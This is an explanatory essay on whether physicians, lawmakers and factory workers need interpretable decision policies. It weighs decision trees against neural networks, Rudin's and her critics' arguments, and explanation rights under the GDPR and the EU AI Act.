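# Do physicians, lawmakers and factory workers need interpretable decision policies? The arguments and the evidence on what people must understand

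## What an interpretable policy is and who is said to need one

An interpretable policy is a decision rule that a person can read and follow. In computer science, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, whether people wrote the rule or a machine learned it. This differs from a public policy, which a government adopts. A treatment guideline on a hospital ward is a policy, and so is the program that steers a drone. Some machine learning researchers build algorithms that learn policies in the form of short lists of rules or small diagrams. They often justify this work by arguing that people who act on an algorithm's decisions, or are responsible for them, must understand the reasons for them.

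The claim is usually that physicians, lawmakers and factory workers need to know why an algorithm made its choice. A physician treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may have an algorithm recommend a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. A lawmaker may have to vote on a tax schedule that an algorithm drew up. A factory worker may see an algorithm reject a part that looks perfectly good.

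Medicine is the usual example. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, assume that models for applications like medicine should be interpretable. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (2024), on sepsis treatment, explains that experts who cannot see what drives a recommendation have trouble finding its errors, and that clinicians may hesitate to adopt it. For public officials, *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) describes a hypothetical algorithm that learns which regulations people should follow while it allocates vaccines, medication or days of school closure, and concludes that its strategies must be presented in a form people can understand. Factory workers are among the operators covered by the argument of Silva, Killian and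 colleagues (2019) in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, although the paper's own examples are healthcare and aviation. They write that operators must be able to follow step-by-step procedures or hold machines accountable.

Papers tend to state these motives in the first paragraph and move on. Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that many papers treat the value of interpretability as an axiom. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), which announced a workshop on interpretable policies, still listed "why learn interpretable policies?" among the workshop's open questions.

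### Policies and reinforcement learning

A policy π is a mapping from states to actions, π: S → A. The state is everything the policy takes into account, and the action is one of the available options. For the physician, the state is the patient's readings and history, and the action is a dose. For the factory worker, the state is a camera image and some measurements, and the action is to pass or reject the part. A tax schedule is also a policy, since it maps every income to a tax bill. Researchers also treat a person's decision-making habits as a policy. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and Jarrett (2023) fit a readable policy to data on how doctors diagnose Alzheimer's disease.

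Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The program observes a state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and arrives in a new state, many times over, and the training changes the policy so that the rewards add up to more. The quantity to maximize is

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, π(s₀)) + γR(s₁, π(s₁)) + γ²R(s₂, π(s₂)) + … ]

where E stands for the average over chance, R is the reward, sₜ is the state at step t, and γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count.

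That sum over time separates a policy from a single prediction. A prediction that a tumour is malignant can be judged on its own, but whether a dose is good depends partly on the condition it leaves the patient in an hour later. *SPOT* (2025), a paper on training readable policies, points out that what a policy does in one state also affects which other states it encounters. So a physician who asks "why this dose?" may need to know what the algorithm would do next.

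Some policies are simple enough to state in one sentence. Kohler and colleagues draw a square of four cells with a goal in the bottom right corner, where the best policy is to move right if the agent is in the left column and down otherwise. This policy is a decision tree, a model that reaches a decision through yes-or-no questions, and such trees are the standard example of an interpretable policy. Physicians already know the format because many clinical guidelines use it, as *POETREE* (2022) notes.

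### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

The strongest reinforcement learning methods usually produce neural networks, whose outputs come from long chains of multiplication and addition. When a network has millions of parameters, nobody can follow the calculation, so the model is opaque, or a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts proprietary models as black boxes, so even a short formula is a black box if its owner keeps it secret.

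One response is to keep the opaque policy and add a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method is used to explain the policy's outputs, for example by scoring how much each input contributed. The other is to have a readable model make the decision. Rudin argues that the two differ in principle, because a readable model is its own explanation, while a separate explanation can only approximate the black box. If it matched the black box completely, one could discard the black box and use the explanation instead.

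A decision tree can be an interpretable policy or a post-hoc explanation, depending on whether it makes the decisions. Researchers often train a network and then train a decision tree to imitate it. If a hospital runs the tree, the tree is an interpretable policy, and what the network would have done no longer affects patients. If the hospital runs the network and shows staff the tree, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong about the network's decision for a particular patient. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 54 works under policies that people can understand directly and 34 under surrogate models, which explain another policy. Decision trees account for 10 works in the first group and 17 in the second.

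### One patient, worked both ways

The following example, including its thresholds, is invented and is not medical guidance. A nurse can either call the doctor now or check the patient again in an hour. The decision tree has three questions.

1. Is the systolic blood pressure (the upper reading) below 100? If yes, go to question 2. If no, go to question 3.
2. Is the patient taking more than 22 breaths a minute? If yes, call. If no, recheck in an hour.
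3. Is the oxygen saturation below 92 percent? If yes, call. If no, recheck in an hour.

The patient has a blood pressure of 94, takes 26 breaths a minute and has an oxygen saturation of 95 percent. Since 94 is below 100, the nurse goes to question 2, and since 26 is more than 22, the nurse calls the doctor. The nurse makes two comparisons and does not use the oxygen reading.

Now the same patient with a very small neural network. The first step is to rescale the readings:

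- pressure: p = (94 − 120) / 20 = −1.3
- breathing: b = (26 − 16) / 4 = 2.5
- oxygen: o = (95 − 96) / 2 = −0.5

Next come two "hidden units", which are weighted sums in which zero replaces any negative result:

- h₁ = −0.8p + 0.6b + 0.1o − 0.5 = 1.04 + 1.50 − 0.05 − 0.50 = 1.99
- h₂ = 0.3p − 0.4b − 0.9o + 0.2 = −0.39 − 1.00 + 0.45 + 0.20 = −0.74, which becomes 0

Each action then gets a score, and the higher score wins:

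- call: 0.9h₁ + 1.1h₂ − 0.3 = 1.491
- recheck: −0.5h₁ − 0.7h₂ + 0.6 = −0.395

The nurse calls the doctor, as before, but only after 26 arithmetic operations and three comparisons. The intermediate value 1.99 corresponds to nothing that a nurse has a word for. Most people can't work through even slightly larger networks by hand. In the blog post *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Silva describes trying to do so with a network that has four inputs and four hidden units and balances a pole on a moving cart. Silva gave up after several minutes, with a wrong answer.

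Suppose the patient's breathing slows to 20. In the tree, the answer to question 2 changes to no, and the nurse rechecks in an hour. With the network, the nurse has to redo the sums, which give 0.681 for calling and 0.055 for rechecking. The two policies agreed an hour ago but now disagree, and nothing in the first calculation showed that they would.

### Following one decision and reading the whole policy

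The tree has a property that the network lacks, usually called simulatability. Simulatability is how easily a person can work out by hand what a model will do with a given input. Lipton, who was writing about predictions and set reinforcement learning aside, distinguished two senses of the term, one in which a person can follow a single decision from input to output in reasonable time, and another in which a person can take in the entire model at once. Recent definitions often combine the two. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for instance, requires that a person be able to both inspect the whole model and calculate its output.

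They give a person different things. The nurse who followed one decision learned why this patient needed a doctor. Someone who reads all three questions can find a hole in the policy: question 2 comes up only when blood pressure is low, so a patient with a pressure of 125 and a saturation of 93 percent waits an hour even at 40 breaths a minute. No amount of following the first patient's path would have shown that. (The network, as it happens, gets this patient right, with 2.175 for calling against −0.775. A readable policy can be the worse policy.)

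As a tree gets deeper, it can lose one kind of simulatability and keep the other. If every path through a tree has d questions, the whole tree can have up to 2ᵈ − 1. That is as many as 1,023 questions if each patient is asked ten, and more than a million if each is asked twenty. A nurse could still follow one patient through such a tree in a minute or two, but nobody could read the whole tree and say what it does. The ward network above has only 14 weights, which fit on an index card, and someone with enough time could chart how its decision changes with each reading. Lipton therefore concludes that trees, rule lists and linear models are not inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network.

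In practice, trees have to grow deep to imitate neural networks, according to Kohler and colleagues in their workshop paper. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, report that the resulting rules often stay too complex for people to understand. The common remedy is to cap the tree's size, but where to set the cap is a matter of judgement. Rudin cites the old psychological estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, which would allow the ward tree but not much more.

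A short tree can still be unreadable if its variables mean nothing to the reader. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) therefore asks for understandable variables as well as an understandable structure. A threshold on a transformed quantity, for example, may mean nothing to a decision maker. Silva admits that the tree for the pole and cart has this problem, where one test is whether the pole angle exceeds −0.41.

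### What there is to understand, and what "needed" means

A physician who says "I need to understand this algorithm" may want to know why it recommends this dose for this patient, how the whole policy works, including what it does with patients unlike this one, or what evidence shows that it works, such as a trial in which patients did better with it. A person can know any one of these without knowing the others.

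The claim that physicians, lawmakers and factory workers need interpretable policies is about understanding a whole policy, and it is not obvious that they are the people who need to. According to the University of York's guidance page *interpretability requirements*, end users need explanations of individual decisions, and it is mainly developers who need to understand the whole model, because they have to predict when it will go wrong. On this view, a physician or factory worker needs an explanation of one dose or one rejected part, and engineers need the readable policy. Lawmakers differ because they vote on a whole tax schedule before anyone knows which taxpayers it will apply to. Most experiments with human subjects test explanations of single predictions, so they provide direct evidence about what physicians need but only indirect evidence about what lawmakers need.

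Evidence that a tool works sometimes replaces the other two kinds of understanding. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), a paper on deep learning in clinical care, observes that doctors who are not laboratory specialists rely on blood tests every day. They know a test's sensitivity (how often it catches the disease) and specificity (how often it correctly clears people without it), but often have little idea how the test works internally. Lipton similarly argues that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing.

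"Needed", like "understand", can mean different things, and often it means needed for acceptance. *Data Analytics in Operations Management* (2019), a review, argues that a decision maker in a field like medicine is unlikely to accept a recommendation without being able to see how the model reached it. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021), which builds decision trees for rationing ventilators, suggests that policy makers and care providers may be more willing to accept readable rules. These are predictions about behaviour, and they could be true even if decisions get worse, because people may also accept a rule that is clear but badly designed.

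Accountability is a separate need, because somebody has to justify the rationing rule to the families of patients who did not get a ventilator and be open about the ethical choices in it. This need would remain even if reading the rule didn't help doctors make better decisions. The law may impose further duties. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), an interview study with people who work on such models in industry, a very large share of the participants named compliance as a main reason for wanting interpretability, though they may be wrong about what the law requires.

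In the same interviews, every participant in healthcare and finance made the strongest version of the claim, that a person has no way to reconsider a decision without an explanation of the prediction. Here "needed" means needed for deciding well. Experimenters can test this by giving the explanation to some people but not others, then counting how often each group follows bad advice and rejects good advice.

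## Arguments for and against requiring decisions that people can understand

One argument for the requirement is that people who can see an algorithm's reasons will make better decisions, which experiments could refute. Other arguments are about what people owe one another, such as the claim that a government owes its citizens reasons, and no experiment could refute that claim.

### Catching mistakes

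The healthcare and finance staff who told interviewers that nobody can reconsider a decision without an explanation were making an argument about mistakes:

1. Every algorithm makes some mistakes that matter.
2. A person can catch such a mistake only by seeing the reasons for the decision.
3. So people who act on an algorithm's decisions must be able to see its reasons.

A well-known case from medicine supports requiring decisions that people can understand. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and the most accurate, a neural network, ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The records it learned from were accurate, but hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The ranking was therefore correct for patients who received the usual care, but using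 it to decide whom to send home could have killed people. More testing on past records would not have exposed the problem, because those records already contained the effect of the treatment. A doctor would question the model after reading that it treats asthma as lowering the risk of death.

An explanation of one asthmatic patient's score might have been enough to reveal that mistake, but other mistakes are visible only in the whole policy. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The score leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to account for the seriousness themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A list of the factors that raised one defendant's score might not reveal the omission, while anyone who could read the full formula would see it.

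The weak point is the word "only" in the second premise. A factory worker who doubts that a part is defective can measure it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) strongly support readable models, but in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* they concede that interpretability is probably unnecessary where people can verify or change the decision afterwards, as with software that outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. One of Rudin's own cases also counts against "only". A neural network that read chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. Rudin writes that this would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even an explained one, but the researchers noticed it with a black box model.

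How much people need the reasons for a decision depends on what else they can check. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* concludes that explanations matter more in hospitals in poorer countries, where clinicians often can't order a confirming test or ask a specialist. The sepsis dose is hard to check in any hospital, because a patient who gets worse after the drug may have been given the wrong dose or may have been getting worse anyway.

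### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin agrees that people have to find errors, and argues that they should look for them in the model itself:

1. In high-stakes decisions, people need an account of the model that is true of it.
2. A post-hoc explanation of a black box will sometimes be false, and the reader can't tell when.
3. A readable model that is just as accurate usually exists.
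4. So high-stakes decisions should use readable models, not black boxes with explanations attached.

Rudin also uses COMPAS to support the second premise. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the COMPAS scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, without using race itself. A formula can therefore closely match a model's outputs while using a factor that the model does not use.

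Rudin goes further and says that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust any of them. That doesn't seem to follow, since physicians also rely on blood tests that are sometimes wrong. But physicians know a test's error rate, while an explanation's errors may cluster among unusual patients, the ones physicians most want help with.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reject the first premise instead. They point out that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false, and that an explanation can be useful in the same way. If it lets a doctor predict how the output would change when a patient's readings change, the doctor has a working understanding of the system even though the explanation doesn't reproduce the calculation. Experiments can check whether people do gain that ability. This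 is a good reply for ordinary cases, but it is weaker for a patient whose case the explanation gets wrong. Hatherley (2025) is less hopeful in *Data over dialogue*, concluding that post-hoc methods can't currently overcome the opacity of medical AI, and that some explanations may make the systems less useful to clinicians.

The third premise is the most surprising, because many people assume that accuracy and readability pull against each other. Rudin's main exhibit is a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

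- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS found it by searching for the list that minimises

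(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by cutting the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Fewer inputs also mean fewer typing errors. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, the chance of at least one error among 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent. For the three facts that the list uses, it is about 3 percent. (This is an advantage of short models more than of readable ones. A black box with three inputs would have it too.)

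Why should a short list do so well? Rudin's answer is the argument from many equally good models. For a given set of data, the "Rashomon set" contains every model whose accuracy comes close to the best:

{ f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε }

where ε is a small tolerance. Real data are finite and noisy, so this set is often large. Suppose a model gets 70 percent of 1,000 test cases right. Chance alone can easily move that figure by 1.4 percentage points in either direction, so the test gives little reason to prefer it to a very different model that scores 69. When a large and varied collection of models all do about equally well, some of them are probably simple. In that case a researcher who searches hard enough can have both readability and accuracy.

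Rudin presents her conclusion as likely, and the argument supports that. Most of the supporting cases use tables of meaningful facts, such as age or debt. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, readable models did as well as black boxes. In a project on New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1 percent of each other on a fixed set of data, and the big gains came when the team could interpret the results and correct the data.

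Images are a harder case for transparent models. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* says that transparency typically limits performance on complex scans. Rudin's counterexample is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as one sparrow's throat with another's. Its accuracy came close to that of ordinary networks. A person can see which throats the network matched but cannot work out by hand how similar the network would rate them, so it is less simulatable than a short decision tree.

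Making policies interpretable may be even harder, because a slightly worse decision can lead to a worse situation for the next one. Rudin, Chen and colleagues list interpretable reinforcement learning as one of ten open technical challenges. The measured loss in performance from using readable policies varies.

If many models are equally accurate but disagree about individuals, a readable model's reasons are only one set among many that fit the data. The list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man because of his age and sex, but another model that is just as accurate overall might not. He can learn exactly why this list flagged him, but not whether he is dangerous. Rudin says explicitly that such explanations describe how a model works, not how the world works.

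Rudin proposes a more modest rule than her paper's title suggests. It would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither version would require a hospital to accept more errors in order to use a model that people can understand.

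### Answering for an order

A physician who signs a drug order has to answer for it. According to the argument from responsibility, this means giving the reasons why the order was right, which nobody can do when it came from an opaque model, so physicians should not sign such orders. Rudin, Chen and colleagues add that black boxes turn computer-aided decisions into automated ones, because physicians who can't follow the reasoning have nothing to contribute.

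This confuses the reasons for a model's output with the physician's reasons for relying on it. A physician could tell a family that the dose came from a tool that had outperformed usual care in a trial, that the hospital had tested it on its own patients, and that nothing about this patient suggested an exception. That answer doesn't describe how the tool works internally, but it is still decent, and perhaps better than many doctors could give for a dose they chose out of habit. Hatherley and colleagues defend such answers, and would add what they call institutional explanations, such as who designed the system and what the designers did to avoid bias.

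A physician could also pass on a post-hoc explanation, but it may not give the algorithm's real reason. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who cites lack of money when turning down a project, but is really worried about how it would affect their own job. Lack of money is a good reason, but the manager will still refuse if the money turns up. Similarly, a nurse may tell a family that the algorithm raised the dose because the patient's blood pressure was low. If the algorithm was responding to something else, the dose can stay high after the pressure recovers, and the family will rightly feel misled.

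The physician's answer also works better for typical patients than for unusual ones. "Nothing suggested an exception" is a good reason only if the physician could have recognised an exception, which is again the problem of catching mistakes.

Responsibility can also end up with the wrong people. Rudin notes that the company that sells a risk score profits from it, while a prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error in the inputs. A physician who must sign for a tool that nobody outside the company is allowed to inspect is in a similarly bad position. Possible remedies are to let outsiders inspect the tool or to hold the company responsible for it, and concern about responsibility is no reason to prefer the first.

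*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This fits the physician's position, because when a tool only advises, a person can still justify the decision.

### Reasons for a law

For laws, which bind people who never agreed to them, the case for requiring understandable decisions doesn't depend on better results. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) defines A as accountable to B for some conduct if A must justify the conduct to B and may face a sanction if B finds the justification inadequate. A bank that refuses a loan might cite its model's track record or, to take a fanciful example, divine providence. To decide which justifications the applicant should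 have to accept, Binns turns to "public reason", the principle in political philosophy that those who make rules for everyone must be able to justify them on grounds that all reasonable people could share. Binns cites the philosopher David Estlund's example that even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, that would not make it permissible to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

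An opaque algorithm that draws up a tax schedule is in much the same position as the Pope. It may be right about which rates would serve the country best, but "the network worked it out" gives taxpayers nothing to examine. Set out as an argument:

1. A state may coerce people only on grounds that they could share.
2. Nobody can offer such grounds for a rule if nobody knows the reasons for it.
3. So a legislature should not enact rules whose reasons are locked inside an opaque model.

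Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of authority. Suppose a town uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables, notifies them in secret and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up some litter. Lazar argues that because the constable can't show that the town granted this power, the town failed to grant it. For Lazar, power over a community must be public, meaning that a reasonably competent citizen could find out whether officials are using it properly. Lazar thinks officials owe explanations primarily to the whole community, and that they can meet this duty by explaining the decision system without explaining every decision. The argument is therefore mainly about whole policies, which is rare in this debate.

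*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) argues that individuals in hierarchical institutions they can't freely leave have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to argue their case to those in charge and to adjust their behaviour to the rules. To do this, they need to know the rules and what justifies them.

The best reply to the second premise comes from Binns, who argues that a system's purpose can matter more than how it works. For example, knowing whether a search engine favours popular results or new ones may be more useful than knowing how it ranks them. Lawmakers could likewise publish the goal they gave the algorithm, such as a particular balance between revenue and equality, and defend it in public.

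Hatherley and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher Anders Søgaard that also applies here. A model has training opacity if experts can't explain how it resulted from its training data, and inference opacity if they can't explain why a given input leads to a given output. A tax schedule with five brackets has no inference opacity, even if a neural network found the rates. Every citizen can look up what they owe, and the legislature can debate each bracket. There may be no explanation of why the top rate is 41 percent and not 38, but human lawmakers often have no better explanation than that they compromised. The argument is therefore much stronger against an opaque program that assesses each taxpayer than against a readable schedule that an opaque program proposed.

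Other philosophers doubt that there is a right to explanations. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (2023), Taylor argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a summary by the research group MINT. These objections weaken the case for giving every loan applicant an explanation more than they weaken the case for Lazar's duty to the public. Lazar asks readers to imagine a state that governs well but whose citizens can't possibly find out whether it is using its power legitimately, and good outcomes don't seem to make up for that.

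### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Opponents of the requirement argue that doctors should be willing to use an opaque algorithm if it has passed a trial. Doctors already use many treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Opponents say doctors are right to use such treatments when trials have shown that they work, and that the same reasoning applies to the algorithm.

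Understandable theories have also done harm, and a plausible one can delay testing of whether a practice works. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the removal of the whole breast and surrounding tissue, because it seemed plausible that removing more tissue would stop more cancers from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

Suppose an interpretable model catches 90 of every 100 cases of sepsis and a black box catches 93. A hospital that picks the interpretable model misses three more patients in every hundred, unless its staff can use the model's reasons to catch at least three that it missed. Some writers have therefore called a preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box,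 and that this preference is enough to give designers a reason to build one, since an accurate tool doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. This argument doesn't apply where doctors would use the black box anyway.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, dispute the comparison with drugs. They say that medicine already requires different levels of understanding for different tools, and that only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine because it can fail in ways that the operator has to control. They also argue that hospitals can use both trials and explanations. Trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol patients unlike those in ordinary practice. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something clinically absurd, its developers can drop the model before paying for a trial.

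Unlike a pill, which is the same molecule in every hospital, a model can become less accurate when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment. A policy also picks different actions for different patients, so a trial mostly tests the choices that come up often. In a trial of 2,000 patients, a condition that affects one person in a thousand will turn up about twice. The trial can show that the policy does better on average and still provide almost no evidence about what it does for those two people. Someone who can read the policy can look that up. The comparison with aspirin doesn't justify using an opaque system that has never been through a trial.

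### False reassurance

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning in medicine, and her colleagues have argued that explanations can make things worse. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the critique, explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but not decide whether to trust it about one patient. Users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for that patient, so they fall back on unsupported intuition. On this view, hospitals should rely on careful validation and not on explanations at the bedside.

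Heatmaps are the clearest case. Suppose a heatmap highlights a kidney on a scan. The doctor assumes that the model detected the kidney, but the model may have responded to something else in the same place. Rudin gives the example of a dog picture whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so the model could answer "flute" and still produce a sensible-looking heatmap.

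Cinà and colleagues reply that this mostly applies to images, because a patient's glucose level, unlike a single pixel, means something by itself. If an explanation shows that a model treated a worrying lab result as harmless, the doctor has a specific reason to overrule the model. That seems right, and the sepsis dose also depends on readings that doctors understand. But the doctor still has to trust that the explanation is faithful, and has to know enough to see when the model weighs a reading badly.

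Readable models may have the same problem. In a 2020 talk, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people caught fewer of a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when it was a black box. Rudin, Chen and colleagues write that interpretable models don't create trust, and only let people decide whether to trust. The experiment suggests that people may make that decision badly. Ghassemi proposed telling doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data came from a different population, and using transparency for audits. Auditors can make much better use of transparency because they can spend weeks studying a whole policy, while a doctor may have only a minute for each patient.

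### People can't fully explain themselves either

An experienced doctor may look at a patient, decide that something is wrong, and struggle to say why. When experts give reasons, those reasons often don't match how they reached the judgement. Yet patients accept both the judgement and the explanation. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that critics hold post-hoc explanations to a higher standard than human ones without justifying the difference.

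One answer is that the reasons people give can influence their later decisions, even when those reasons are bad descriptions of how they decided. A doctor who says "I raised the dose because the blood pressure was low" has committed to a reason. Colleagues can object that the blood pressure was normal, or ask why another patient with the same blood pressure got less, which gives the doctor some incentive to be consistent. If people object to a post-hoc explanation of a neural network's decision, the network will still make the same decision next time unless its developers change it.

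Algorithms can also affect more people than individual experts do. Lazar points out that one design choice in COMPAS can affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, while a doctor's odd habit affects only that doctor's patients. And if human experts explain themselves poorly, hospitals could ask for better reasons from everyone instead of excusing opaque algorithms. Clinical guidelines already encourage doctors to give them. The comparison does rule out rejecting an algorithm for being opaque and then handing the decision to a person whose judgement is less accurate and no clearer.

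### A dose, a part and a law

These arguments are much stronger for some of the three groups than for others. The case that people need reasons in order to decide well is weakest for factory workers, because a gauge or a second inspection can often show whether a part is defective. The exceptions are flaws that can be found only by destroying the part.

Workers may have a different claim, however. If a factory uses the system's rejections to rate the people who made the parts, those workers are subject to the algorithm as well as operating it. Vredenburgh's argument might then apply to them, to the extent that a job counts as an institution people can't freely leave. A worker who wants to dispute a bad rating needs to know the rules behind it, even if knowing them doesn't improve the parts.

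The comparison with aspirin is persuasive in the physician's case because a hospital can test a dosing policy on patients and count how many survive. But this test measures how well the policy works on average, and the policy may still be wrong for an unusual patient. An explanation of the decision for that patient could help the physician if it is faithful to how the policy made the decision and the physician knows enough to judge it.

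The comparison with aspirin is weakest for laws. A government can try out some measures in a few towns first, but a national tax schedule usually reaches everyone at once, and its effects take years to appear and are hard to separate from other changes in the economy. Lawmakers therefore have to rely more on reasons and less on results when they vote. Even a successful trial would not settle the matter, because people can disagree about what counts as success. If a schedule raises total income but makes the poorest tenth slightly poorer, someone has to decide which effect matters more and justify that decision to the people who lose.

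## What the law requires to be explained

None of the main European and American rules on automated decisions requires a model that people can read. Some require an explanation, usually for the person the decision affects and not for the physician or worker who uses the algorithm. Yet in interviews, people who build models in industry often gave legal compliance as a main reason for wanting interpretability.

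### A refused phone contract

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a computer with no human involved when the effects on them are legal or similarly significant. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article contains the word "explanation", which appears only in the preamble, so it was long unclear how much an organisation had to reveal.

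In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what the law requires to be explained. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a bad risk. The credit company sent CK a score that showed very good credit standing, and explained only that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. An Austrian court suspected that this information was false and asked an expert what CK would need to check it. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and a year's worth of scores from the same formula so that she could check the rest.

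The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't refuse on the ground that its calculations are too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A lender could give this kind of counterfactual explanation by saying, for example, that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had made two fewer late payments.

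So a company can break this rule even with a readable model, because a formula that a statistician could follow is no use to CK unless someone translates it. A short decision tree would be easy to translate, but the judgment lets companies keep a neural network if they can accurately explain what it did.

A post-hoc explanation that names the wrong factor doesn't describe the procedure the company "actually applied", so Rudin's worry about unfaithful explanations is also a legal risk. The Court held that the company must explain why CK's real profile differed from the score it had sent her. But it set no standard for how closely an explanation must match the model, the most important question for post-hoc methods.

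The right also covers much less than the whole policy. CK could learn what would have got her the contract without learning how the company scores anyone else. If the company claims that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court held that Austrian law may not deny access in such cases as a general rule, as it had done.

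In a hospital, these rights belong to the patient. They apply only to decisions that a computer makes alone, so Article 22 would not normally cover a physician's decision to prescribe a recommended dose after considering it. However, in an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes. A physician who signs whatever the algorithm recommends looks rather similar, but the reasoning may not carry over because a prescription is not a contract.

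### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring. Annex I lists product safety laws. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment. Many medical devices qualify this way. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. For the sepsis algorithm, the provider would be a software company and the deployer the hospital.

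*Article 13*, as the European Commission publishes it, covers what the provider must tell a deployer, such as a hospital. The system must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and what risks the provider can foresee. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose system can't explain individual outputs is not obviously in breach. The general duty of transparency still applies, however, and regulators could read it strictly. Most of the information the article requires is similar to what physicians know about a blood test.

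*Article 14*, on human oversight, comes closest to the claim that physicians need to understand algorithms. The provider must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it misbehaves, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it. The article qualifies all of this with "as appropriate and proportionate". It mentions taking available interpretation tools into account, which might include heatmaps, but it doesn't require the model itself to be readable. Legislators seem to have expected people who understand a system to catch its mistakes, but also to have worried that they might not, since the article requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

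*Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of individual decisions from the deployer. It goes beyond the GDPR because it also covers decisions a human made based on a system's output. The deployer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision, which is much less than explaining how the model works.

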